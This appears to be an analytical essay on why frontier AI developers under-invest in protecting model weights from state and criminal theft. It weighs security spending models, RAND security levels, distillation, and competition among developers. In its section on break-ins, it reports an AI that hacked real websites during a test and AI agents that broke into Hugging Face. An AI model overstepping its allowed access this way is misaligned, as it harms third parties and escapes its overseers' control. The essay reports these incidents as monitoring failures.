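Each added layer of defence along a single route lowers the chance of a breach, without this threshold. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers fail independently, four layers leave a 6% chance of a breach and eight leave 0.4%. A state with a large stock of unknown flaws might have a 90% chance at each layer, and eight layers would then leave a 43% chance. This is one reason to ask for many layers at SL4 and SL5, but they help only if the developer has covered the other routes too.

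Security that only partly protects a developer against a leading state may still protect it well against everyone else. Closing off the routes criminals use reduces the number of possible thieves, even if the most capable states can still get in. RAND generally recommends that organisations finish one security level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to prepare.

### A near-certain breach

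The second Gordon-Loeb formula, which puts spending in an exponent, can represent a firm whose early spending does little against such an attacker. Suppose a breach is 99% likely without new spending, the firm's own loss would be $10 million and α is 0.00001. The first $100,000 lowers the breach probability only from 99% to 98%. The first dollar reduces the firm's expected loss by 99.5 cents, and each later dollar reduces it by less, so a firm counting only its own losses does best to spend nothing.

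If the breach would also cost other people $10 million, the first dollar spent on security saves the firm and those people a combined $1.99. The best amount to spend is then about $6.85 million.

| Loss counted | Best spending | Remaining breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 99% |
| $12 million | $1.8 million | 83% |
| $20 million | $6.85 million | 50% |
| $40 million | $13.7 million | 25% |
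| $100 million | $22.9 million | 10% |

Counting external costs can thus raise the best spending from zero to a large sum. A firm that voluntarily spent the $6.85 million would save itself only $4.9 million, so it would lose $1.9 million while everyone else gained $4.9 million. In the earlier worked example, where a breach was 60% likely, an equal external cost raised the best spending under this formula by just $136,000.

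These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured the breach function of a frontier AI developer facing a state, and the result depends heavily on the formula. Under the fraction formula, the same firm would spend about $895,000 if it counted only its own losses and $1.3 million if it counted everyone's, so its spending would not jump from zero. The exponent formula is the better guide if cheap defences mostly block routes that a state can bypass. That seems plausible but is unproven.

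The amounts are also far too small for a frontier developer, but the pattern does not depend on them. If the losses and the price of protection were both 100 times larger, the firm would still spend nothing in its own interest, and the best spending for everyone would be $685 million. But if only the losses were larger, so that the firm had $1 billion of its own at stake and α was unchanged, it would spend about $46 million and reduce the breach probability to 1%. A developer with a very valuable model therefore has a reason to defend it, provided it can buy effective defences at a price the model's value justifies.

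### What experts think SL4 and SL5 would take

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and would probably require government help. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND excluded from its SL5 list any measure that needed novel research or might not be feasible, but some of the listed measures did not yet exist, such as a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and allows only limited operations on them.

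The experts also disagreed about particular measures against state attackers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them was cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impractical.

Experts disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered rate limits very useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits should work because the weights file is enormous. At 10 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than six years to leave. But a developer with many customers needs to send out data much faster than that. If its ordinary traffic required two megabytes a second, and a thief could use all of that capacity, the same file would take under 12 days.

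There was overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND includes it in SL4 and judged in 2024 that it was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. SL4 also requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

How many developers need SL4 or SL5 depends on what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, so a developer might need less protection if the most capable states had joined one.

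### Buildings, chips and staff

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a developer would train its most sensitive models and run them internally on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in enclaves within that network, each in a single building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Engineers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, so they would have to test and sign it elsewhere first.

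To reach SL5, data centres need a continuous physical barrier, shielding against radio emissions, and entrances that admit one person at a time. In the most sensitive areas, the computer racks need shielding that reduces the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. IAPS points out that including security features in a data centre's design is easier and cheaper than adding them later. Companies were building data centres at record speed when IAPS wrote, and each one finished without these features makes SL5 more expensive to reach.

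Chips take longer to change than buildings because a manufacturer has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, so developers must ask for them years in advance. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. Manufacturers' security designs also don't cover physical attacks, which a state might carry out through an insider or a supplier.

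Three problems in the draft have no agreed solution:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to find a state's agents, because they lack the government's legal powers and records.
- Nobody can reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has altered to corrupt a model.
- Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand a state. Developers would then have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

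### What it would cost

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The paper proposes starting with a feasibility study and small prototypes that run models but do not train them. The estimate appears to cover whole data centres, which developers would need anyway, so the extra cost of making them secure could be much lower.

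Delay may be a large part of that extra cost. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. The estimate is for delays in getting permits and electricity, but a year lost to secure construction would presumably cost about as much. For a site ten times the size, that would be more than $5 billion.

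Defending against states also slows research, and developers have only begun to measure by how much. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes one attempt. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed its project on them for several months to make ordinary security improvements, because it reasoned that security depends on the weakest link.

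By October, Anthropic had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and was running work in the prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose. The roadmap gives no figure for the loss, and most of the effort did not cover the physical security that real isolation would need. Anthropic also planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, so it seems to have become less doubtful about at least that part.

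### Running a model securely is easier than developing one

The most optimistic recent assessment, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), also concerns running finished models. It proposes SL5 facilities built only for this purpose and concludes that developers or governments could build them now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

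Such a facility has limited connections, fixed software and few people with physical access. Those limits are acceptable for national security work or emergency response, which RAND recommends as early uses. They would hinder researchers, who constantly change their code and need to examine a model closely to improve it. RAND's conclusions of 2024 and 2026 are therefore compatible. A government could perhaps protect a finished model at SL5 today, but because a thief needs only one copy, the developer would still have to protect the model while training and studying it.

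The newer work consists mostly of designs and drafts, so attackers have not tested it yet. IAPS notes that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems. Government help might be necessary for SL5 but not sufficient.

### When money cannot yet buy protection

Economists usually respond to an externality shortfall by making the firm bear more of the loss. In the near-certain breach example, making the firm pay for other people's losses would raise its best spending from zero to $6.85 million. But suppose the only defence that stops the attacker is a chip that no manufacturer sells. No amount of spending this year would lower the breach probability, so the best spending would be zero whether the firm stood to lose $10 million or $10 billion. Liability would give the firm more reason to buy the chip, but the firm would still have to wait for someone to design and produce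 it.

Designing it is also partly an incentive problem, because the benefits are spread across many firms. Suppose the design costs $300 million and would save each of five developers $100 million in expected losses. Together they would gain $500 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. A chip manufacturer could recover the cost through higher prices, but most of its customers are not worried about physical attacks by states and may not want to pay for protection against them.

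Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. The ten that the experts ranked most important included confidential computing, joint investment by governments and companies, and a tamper-resistant module for weights, the kind of device RAND had found missing two years earlier. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from such projects, although RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

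Some obstacles would remain even with plenty of research money. IAPS reports that independent researchers struggle to study how AI chips leak secrets through their emissions, because manufacturers keep the designs private. Developers also cannot solve the problem just by building to an existing standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend adequate control of emissions outside classified facilities, and that some monitoring techniques may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a first draft of its own analysis of such gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, with basic recommendations.

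Because of these lead times, a developer may have good reason to spend money that makes it no safer this year. Suppose preparation would cut the wait for SL5 from three years to six months once the developer needed it, and each year of waiting would carry an expected loss of $400 million. Preparing would then avoid $1 billion of expected losses if the need arose. With a 30% chance of that, preparation would be worth up to $300 million today, ignoring interest. In the one-period Gordon-Loeb model, all of this spending would count as waste, because none of it lowers the breach probability in the year the developer pays.

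## Whether a frontier model's value makes its developer protect it

A developer will pay for protection years before needing it only if a theft could cost it a great deal. One view is that a theft clearly could, because everything a frontier developer sells runs on a few files of model weights, and that the developer would therefore guard those files carefully even if no regulator required it. This argument is more convincing for theft by criminals and competitors than for theft by a state.

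### What the weights are worth

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by July 2026, according to the Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The $2 trillion refers to the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so it is less reliable than an audited figure. Weiss Ratings adds that Anthropic may count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its competitors count only their own share.

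If a developer were valued at $2 trillion, a theft that reduced its value by 1% would cost its shareholders $20 billion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a theft by one percentage point would be worth $200 million a year to them. A developer could therefore spend heavily on security even if it considered only its shareholders' interests.

The cost of training gives a much smaller number. Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, which is about what Anthropic takes in each day at July's rate. Newer models probably cost much more, but even a $2 billion training run would equal only 11 days of that revenue.

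Neither figure measures what a theft would cost the developer. A thief copies the files, so the developer still has the model and can keep selling it. The developer's private loss is only the harm it suffers from someone else having the model too, which depends on who that is and what they do with it.

### What a thief would cost the developer

A criminal who published the weights online would probably do the most commercial damage, because any company with enough computers could then sell the same model for less. If the stolen model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, would have stayed in demand for another six months, and lost a tenth of its customers to cheaper copies, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion in sales. An intelligence service that ran its copy in secret would take no customers. It could pass the model to companies in its own country, but they might struggle to sell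 an obvious copy to American or European businesses.

Damage to the developer's reputation is harder to predict. Home Depot's customers kept shopping there after its 2014 breach, but a bank that gives an AI company confidential documents may react more strongly to news that the company could not protect its own most valuable files. Even then, the bank would gain little by switching if the leading rivals had similar security.

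A developer could lose more from the government's reaction to a security failure than from its customers' reaction. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. The models were Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the government lifted its export controls on them after the company added safeguards (Zimmermann, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, 2026). The dispute was about a flaw in the safeguards, not a theft. People disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was, and Anthropic called it minor (Fortune, 2026).

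At July's rate, Anthropic's entire revenue over eighteen days would be $3.2 billion. If the two models brought in a fifth of that, the shutdown cost about $640 million in sales. A developer that expected similar treatment after a theft would have more of its own money at stake, and its privately optimal security spending would be closer to the social optimum. But the government would first have to learn of the theft, and the best-resourced state attacks rarely become public.

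Lawsuits would probably add less incentive to protect a model. Someone harmed by an attack would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and could not have carried out the attack with another one, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to supply the evidence. Shareholders might have an easier case if a listed company had concealed weak security. The State of AI points out that a company can be held legally liable for the risk factors it states in a prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. But a shareholders' lawsuit compensates investors, not the people a stolen model harms, and a company can protect itself from one by disclosing a weakness without fixing it.

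Disclosure of the theft itself would matter more. Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" in a proposed framework for AI legislation. If developers had to report every such incident they discovered, customers and regulators could react to thefts that would otherwise stay secret.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A developer also loses part of its lead over competitors, but it would have lost much of that lead soon anyway. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, June 2026) put the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most. Anthropic said that month that many other companies might have models in the class of Mythos in six to 12 months, according to eido-askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The gap may already have closed in finding security bugs. OODA Loop's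 *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match the latest American ones at this task, although it lagged at others.

Developers also build models that surpass their own earlier ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks its models pose, which mentioned an unreleased "Model 2". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had made available outside the company.

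Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $300 million a month until rivals match it nine months after release, and a competitor with a stolen copy needs three months to start selling it. A theft on the day of release costs the developer six months of that profit, or $1.8 billion. A theft four months after release costs $600 million. A theft at six months or later costs nothing, so from then on the developer has no commercial reason to guard the model.

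The theft of a model may harm other people for longer than it harms the developer. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after its developer had replaced it with a better one. A stolen copy stops adding to the danger only once anyone can get an equally capable model without safeguards. That may happen soon for some abilities. In CSET's *Chinese AI models narrow cyber gap with US rivals*, the researcher Sam Bresnick suggests that models available to everyone may soon be able to find flaws in code on their own.

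Because developers replace their models quickly, an intruder also has a reason to stay. A state with lasting access to a developer's systems could copy each new model as it appeared, including unreleased ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, and had no plans to release it. Such a model may be the most valuable to steal, because the thief could use it to speed up its own research. The estimate of $1.8 billion for one theft would then be too low, since the developer could lose its lead on every later model.

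### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability by distillation, asking the model many questions and training another model on its answers. Distillation is a standard research technique, but developers forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have distilled American models without permission since at least late 2024. They extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

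The companies reached American models through resellers that hide who the user is, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it makes development faster and training cheaper. The agencies also report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which rivals the leading American models, partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

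Some details in the advisory must be wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general finding has other support from Anthropic, which is not a neutral party. CyberScoop reports that since February 2026 Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation.

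Distillation reduces what a developer can lose from a theft, although it leaves the developer worse off overall. If distillation lets rivals match the model in the earlier example after six months instead of nine, a theft on the day of release costs the developer three months of profit, or $900 million, instead of $1.8 billion.

A distilled model is still a poor substitute for stolen weights. The copier needs a capable model of its own to train, and it can learn only from models that the developer lets people use, with their safeguards on. Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the August assessment, Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and uses a smaller model to shorten and reword what the main model writes between the steps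 of a task.

Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on records of real use. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic considers the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

Blocking distillation would make theft more attractive, as Anthropic acknowledges in the August assessment. Suppose a full copy of a model is worth $5 billion to a state and a distilled copy is worth $3 billion. If the state can already distill the model, an attempted theft with a 50% chance of success adds an expected $1 billion. If new defences cut the value of the distilled copy to $1 billion, the same attempt adds $2 billion. A developer that blocks distillation without improving the security of its weights may therefore face more attempts to steal them.

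### When the private loss and the external cost are both large

A developer can have good reason to spend heavily on protecting a valuable model and still leave a large externality shortfall. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the model's vulnerability is 60%, and the first $20 million of spending halves the chance of a theft. Under the fraction formula from the worked example, the developer's private optimum is about $135 million. The table shows how the social optimum depends on the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

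| External cost of a theft | External cost ÷ developer's own loss (k) | Social optimum | Multiple of the private optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $135 million | 1.0 |
| $2 billion | 1 | $199 million | 1.5 |
| $20 billion | 10 | $494 million | 3.7 |
| $200 billion | 100 | $1.54 billion | 11.4 |

The multiples are close to √(1+k), as the square-root rule predicts. If the external cost is $20 billion, moving from the private to the social optimum would leave the developer about $250 million worse off and everyone else about $1.1 billion better off.

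A higher private loss narrows the gap between the private and social optimum if the loss to others stays the same. If the developer stood to lose $20 billion and others another $20 billion, the developer's private optimum would be about $470 million and the social optimum only 1.4 times as much. But skills that customers pay for, such as writing and repairing code, are also useful to attackers, so the two losses may well grow together.

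Distillation and rapid replacement have the opposite effect, because they may reduce the developer's loss more than anyone else's. If the private loss in the table fell from $2 billion to $1 billion and the external cost stayed at $20 billion, the private optimum would fall by a third, to about $90 million, while the social optimum would barely change, at $482 million.

Nobody has measured k for the theft of a frontier model, and it must vary with the thief. A state that used the model to attack hospitals would cause a very large external cost while taking few of the developer's customers, whereas a state that used it only to help civil servants write letters would harm almost nobody.

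Developers may also care about other people's losses without being forced to. In an early interview, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said that protecting the weights received more of the company's security resources than anything else. He said he was less worried about losing intellectual property than about the technology reaching dangerous people. If the company's budget reflects that concern, it spends more on security than its own financial interest would justify.

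### Which attackers Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures as a defence against attackers other than states. The measures include limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions.

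The company's policy did cover state attacks that use broad techniques against many targets at once, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a state. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic fell short of even this standard, because corporate spies at Amazon and Google, its cloud partners, could extract the weights without much difficulty. The article concedes that doing so would greatly endanger those companies' business and reputation. This risk probably deters the partners quite well, but not a foreign intelligence service, which has no such business to lose.

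Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still listed controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. In August the company again placed sophisticated insiders and states with novel exploits outside the scope of its defences, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard of defending against them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts and a list of the only programs allowed to run. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version.

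When Anthropic excludes an attacker from the scope, it makes no promise to stop that attacker. The controls may still have an effect, since a limit on outgoing data slows down a spy agency as much as a criminal.

Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026, while the list of attackers it aims to stop hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that value brings protection. If Anthropic's loss from a theft also grew sevenfold, its spending should nearly triple, according to the worked example. That could make its existing defences much stronger without taking it to the next RAND level, since an SL4 attacker has ten times the budget and ten times as many people as an SL3 attacker. Much of the protection against states also takes longer than seven months to build.

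Anthropic expects the problem to become harder. It is adding computers at several providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is improving faster than defences are.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the information to two people familiar with the matter and says that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

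The objection has some merit, because outsiders can overlook defences that a company keeps secret, though they can also overlook weaknesses. But it hardly affects the conclusion about state attackers, because Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not promise to stop them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, has also said publicly that neither fully meets SL3.

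The criminals, industrial spies and insiders whom SL3 should stop could publish the weights or sell them to a competitor, so the developer would bear a large part of the loss. External costs therefore explain a failure to reach SL4 better than a failure to reach SL3. If the rating is right, the companies may be neglecting their own interests. Or the level of security that serves them best may be slightly below SL3, because the last few measures would slow their staff too much.

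The problem extends beyond these two companies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that investigators concluded that the top AI data centres then operating were vulnerable to model theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months, and that the most advanced centres under construction probably were too.

### Break-ins and unnoticed failures

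Several incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in developers' security, although nobody is known to have taken model weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to some of Anthropic's models. The key let them use Mythos Preview, an early version of the company's strongest model, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

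The contractors never reached the weights or any customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A company that concentrates its security on its most valuable files will have weaker protection elsewhere, so this breach could have happened even if the company's priorities were sensible.

Monitoring failures are more worrying, because a state would try to copy the weights without anyone noticing. thezvi points out that Anthropic ran a test in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three cases the AI hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, which followed a similar failure at OpenAI. The company probably watches its weights much more closely than its tests, but the case shows that it can miss a large number of unintended connections.

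In the OpenAI case, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Out of Bounds*, Aalok Mehta (2026) attributes the incident to deep flaws in frontier developers' security practices.

### Why protection against states is low

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what developers say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more. One would expect this mismatch if companies consider the full danger when they speak in public but mainly their own losses when they set a budget.

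The shutdown in June suggests that incentives affect what developers do. When the government's action was costing Anthropic sales every day, the company added enough safeguards within 18 days to get its models back. But safeguards of this kind are largely software, and no incentive could make a developer rebuild a data centre that quickly.

Technical limits are therefore part of the explanation. They account well for why no developer is at SL5, which in 2024 required devices that did not exist. No developer can stop determined states either, but this is weaker evidence of technical limits than it seems, because developers have similar incentives as well as the same technology. Technical limits don't explain a rating below SL3, since existing products can provide most of the measures at that level.

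Some of today's limits also result from earlier choices. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". A developer that did not order secure chips or plan a shielded building in 2024 may truthfully say in 2026 that it cannot get them in time.

A developer might also have good reasons to defend against states last. The same money may do more against criminals, and RAND recommends finishing one security level before starting the next. A developer that cared about everyone's losses could follow the same order as one that cared only about its own, so we can infer little about a developer's motives from the order.

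A developer's current spending on measures with long lead times would be better evidence, because these measures bring the developer little immediate benefit and much of their eventual benefit would go to other people. Anthropic's work on isolated networks counts in its favour, but it was still at the prototype stage in October 2026.

The most likely explanation for weak security therefore depends on which security level developers fall short of. No developer could bring model training and research up to SL5 this year, however much it spent, but weak incentives are probably part of the reason developers started preparing so late. If they really are below SL3, poor management or the burden on staff explains this better than technical limits or external costs do.

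That burden may be the largest cost. The measures Rosen says the companies would have to take include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, according to Vidhi Santosh Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, and these could slow the development of new models. In the earlier example, a one-month delay would cost the developer $300 million in profit. If there were a 10% chance of a theft on the day of release, preventing it would save the developer only $180 million on average, so it would do better to accept the risk. If the theft would also cost other people $5 billion, preventing it would save the developer and those people a combined $680 million on average, and the delay would be worthwhile overall.

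## Speed and competition among AI developers

For a developer whose rivals are only months behind, a delay like the one in the last example may cost more than all the guards, shielding and software that strong security requires.

### How security slows research

AI researchers work largely by trial and error, and strong security slows almost every step of an experiment. On an isolated network, a researcher needs approval to bring in new code and may not be able to take detailed results out, because a large file of results could hide part of the model's weights. If only a few dozen people may use the newest model, everyone else has to experiment on an older one. Vetting delays new hires and rules out some good candidates. The developer also has fewer places to run its models, since every data centre that holds a copy needs the same protection. Safety research may suffer most, because much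 of it tests the most capable model for bad behaviour.

Even a modest slowdown uses up a short lead. If security measures slow a developer to 90% of its rival's pace, a three-month lead lasts 30 months. At 75% it lasts a year, and at 50% it lasts six months.

Limits on using AI could slow research especially sharply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If it explains half, researchers who lost the use of AI would slow from 2 to 1.5 times the old pace, a drop of 25%. They would slow much less if they could run the AI inside the isolated network.

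### What a month costs when rivals are close

A delay costs a developer little if its rivals delay by the same amount. The new model in the earlier example earns an extra $300 million a month until rivals match it after nine months, or $2.7 billion in all. If only the developer waits a month, its rivals still catch up on the same date, and it loses $300 million. If everyone waits a month, the developer still earns the full $2.7 billion, but a month later. At 10% annual interest, that delay costs it about $22 million.

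Two developers can therefore both end up with weak security even when both would prefer strong security. Suppose two equally advanced developers would each have to delay their next model by a month to become secure, but would each avoid an expected $180 million in losses from theft. If only one waits, it loses $300 million, made up of $100 million in sales to its rival and $200 million in discounts to keep its other customers. If both wait, neither has to offer discounts, and each loses only about $20 million. The table shows one developer's gain or loss in each case, compared with the case where neither waits.

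| | Rival waits | Rival does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | Gains $160 million | Loses $120 million |
| Developer does not wait | Gains $100 million | No change |

This is the coordination problem from Kunreuther and Heal's game. Here, protection means losing time, and each developer does best by doing what its rival does. Waiting is worthwhile only if a developer is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will wait too. If it has five rivals, and a single one hurrying is enough to remove the benefit of waiting, it has to be about 92% sure that each will wait.

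If a developer gained $200 million by hurrying while its rival waited, the game would instead be a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint delay would need someone to enforce it.

Leading developers say they would prefer to slow down together. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its progress, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes OpenAI as wanting a slower pace. We can't tell from this whether they would keep an unenforced agreement, because a joint delay is attractive in both versions of the game.

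Trent suspects that the call to slow down protects Anthropic's market position. The criticism has some merit, because a joint delay lets the leading company keep its lead while giving up little. A company that is behind may do better by refusing to join.

### When competition favours security

In the game, customers won't pay extra for security, but a government buying AI for intelligence work might. The developer would wait, even if its rival did not, if strong security won it a contract worth more than $120 million in profit. But the government may be satisfied with a finished model in a secure facility, which would leave the developer's research network as exposed as before.

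Security may also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, and the effect is probably stronger for practices that outsiders can see than for secret defences. There may be no effect at all for rules that slow researchers' own work.

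A high risk of theft also weakens the case for hurrying, because a theft would take away the lead that the developer is hurrying to keep. In the earlier example, a theft on the day of release costs the developer $1.8 billion. If such a theft is more than about 17% likely, a month's delay that prevents it pays for itself, even if no rival waits.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But if a country's developers are nine months ahead of such a state and face a 30% chance of a theft that would erase their lead, their expected lead is 6.3 months. If a one-month delay to improve security cut that chance to 10%, the expected lead would rise to 7.2 months. This assumes that the added security works against the state and that the state has the computers to use what it steals. If both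 are true, wanting to stay ahead is a reason to accept some delay.

Developers sometimes give up sales for safety. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because the model could find software flaws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The company lost revenue but not research time, since its own staff could keep using the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept slower research.

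### How a theft from one developer harms the others

A company selling a stolen model would take customers from every developer, not only the victim. A state could use the model to find flaws in the other developers' systems, or to speed up its research until it caught up with all of them. A government alarmed by the theft might restrict every company's models. One developer can do little by itself to reduce these risks. If each of five developers has a 20% chance a year of losing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Perfect security at one of them would lower this only to 59%, while cutting each developer's risk to 5% would lower it to 23%. These figures assume that all five models would be equally useful to the thief. If one developer is clearly ahead, its security matters much more.

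### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version let Anthropic store or deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

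However, the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case for government action.

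Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

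The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. SL4 is among the recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division.

| What AI can do | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
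|---|---|---|
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers | Protections at least as strong as its current ones, covering more kinds of use |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Roughly SL4, plus controls that bind even the chief executive | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats |

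*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated a day earlier and published with its newest model said that the model itself had probably not reached the threshold. By Anthropic's own standard, the industry therefore needs SL4 now or will need it soon, while outside assessments reportedly put the company at or just below SL3.

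METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold even earlier, by 15 July. The policy sets the threshold at a doubling of progress, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's confidential figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

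### The defence and the criticism

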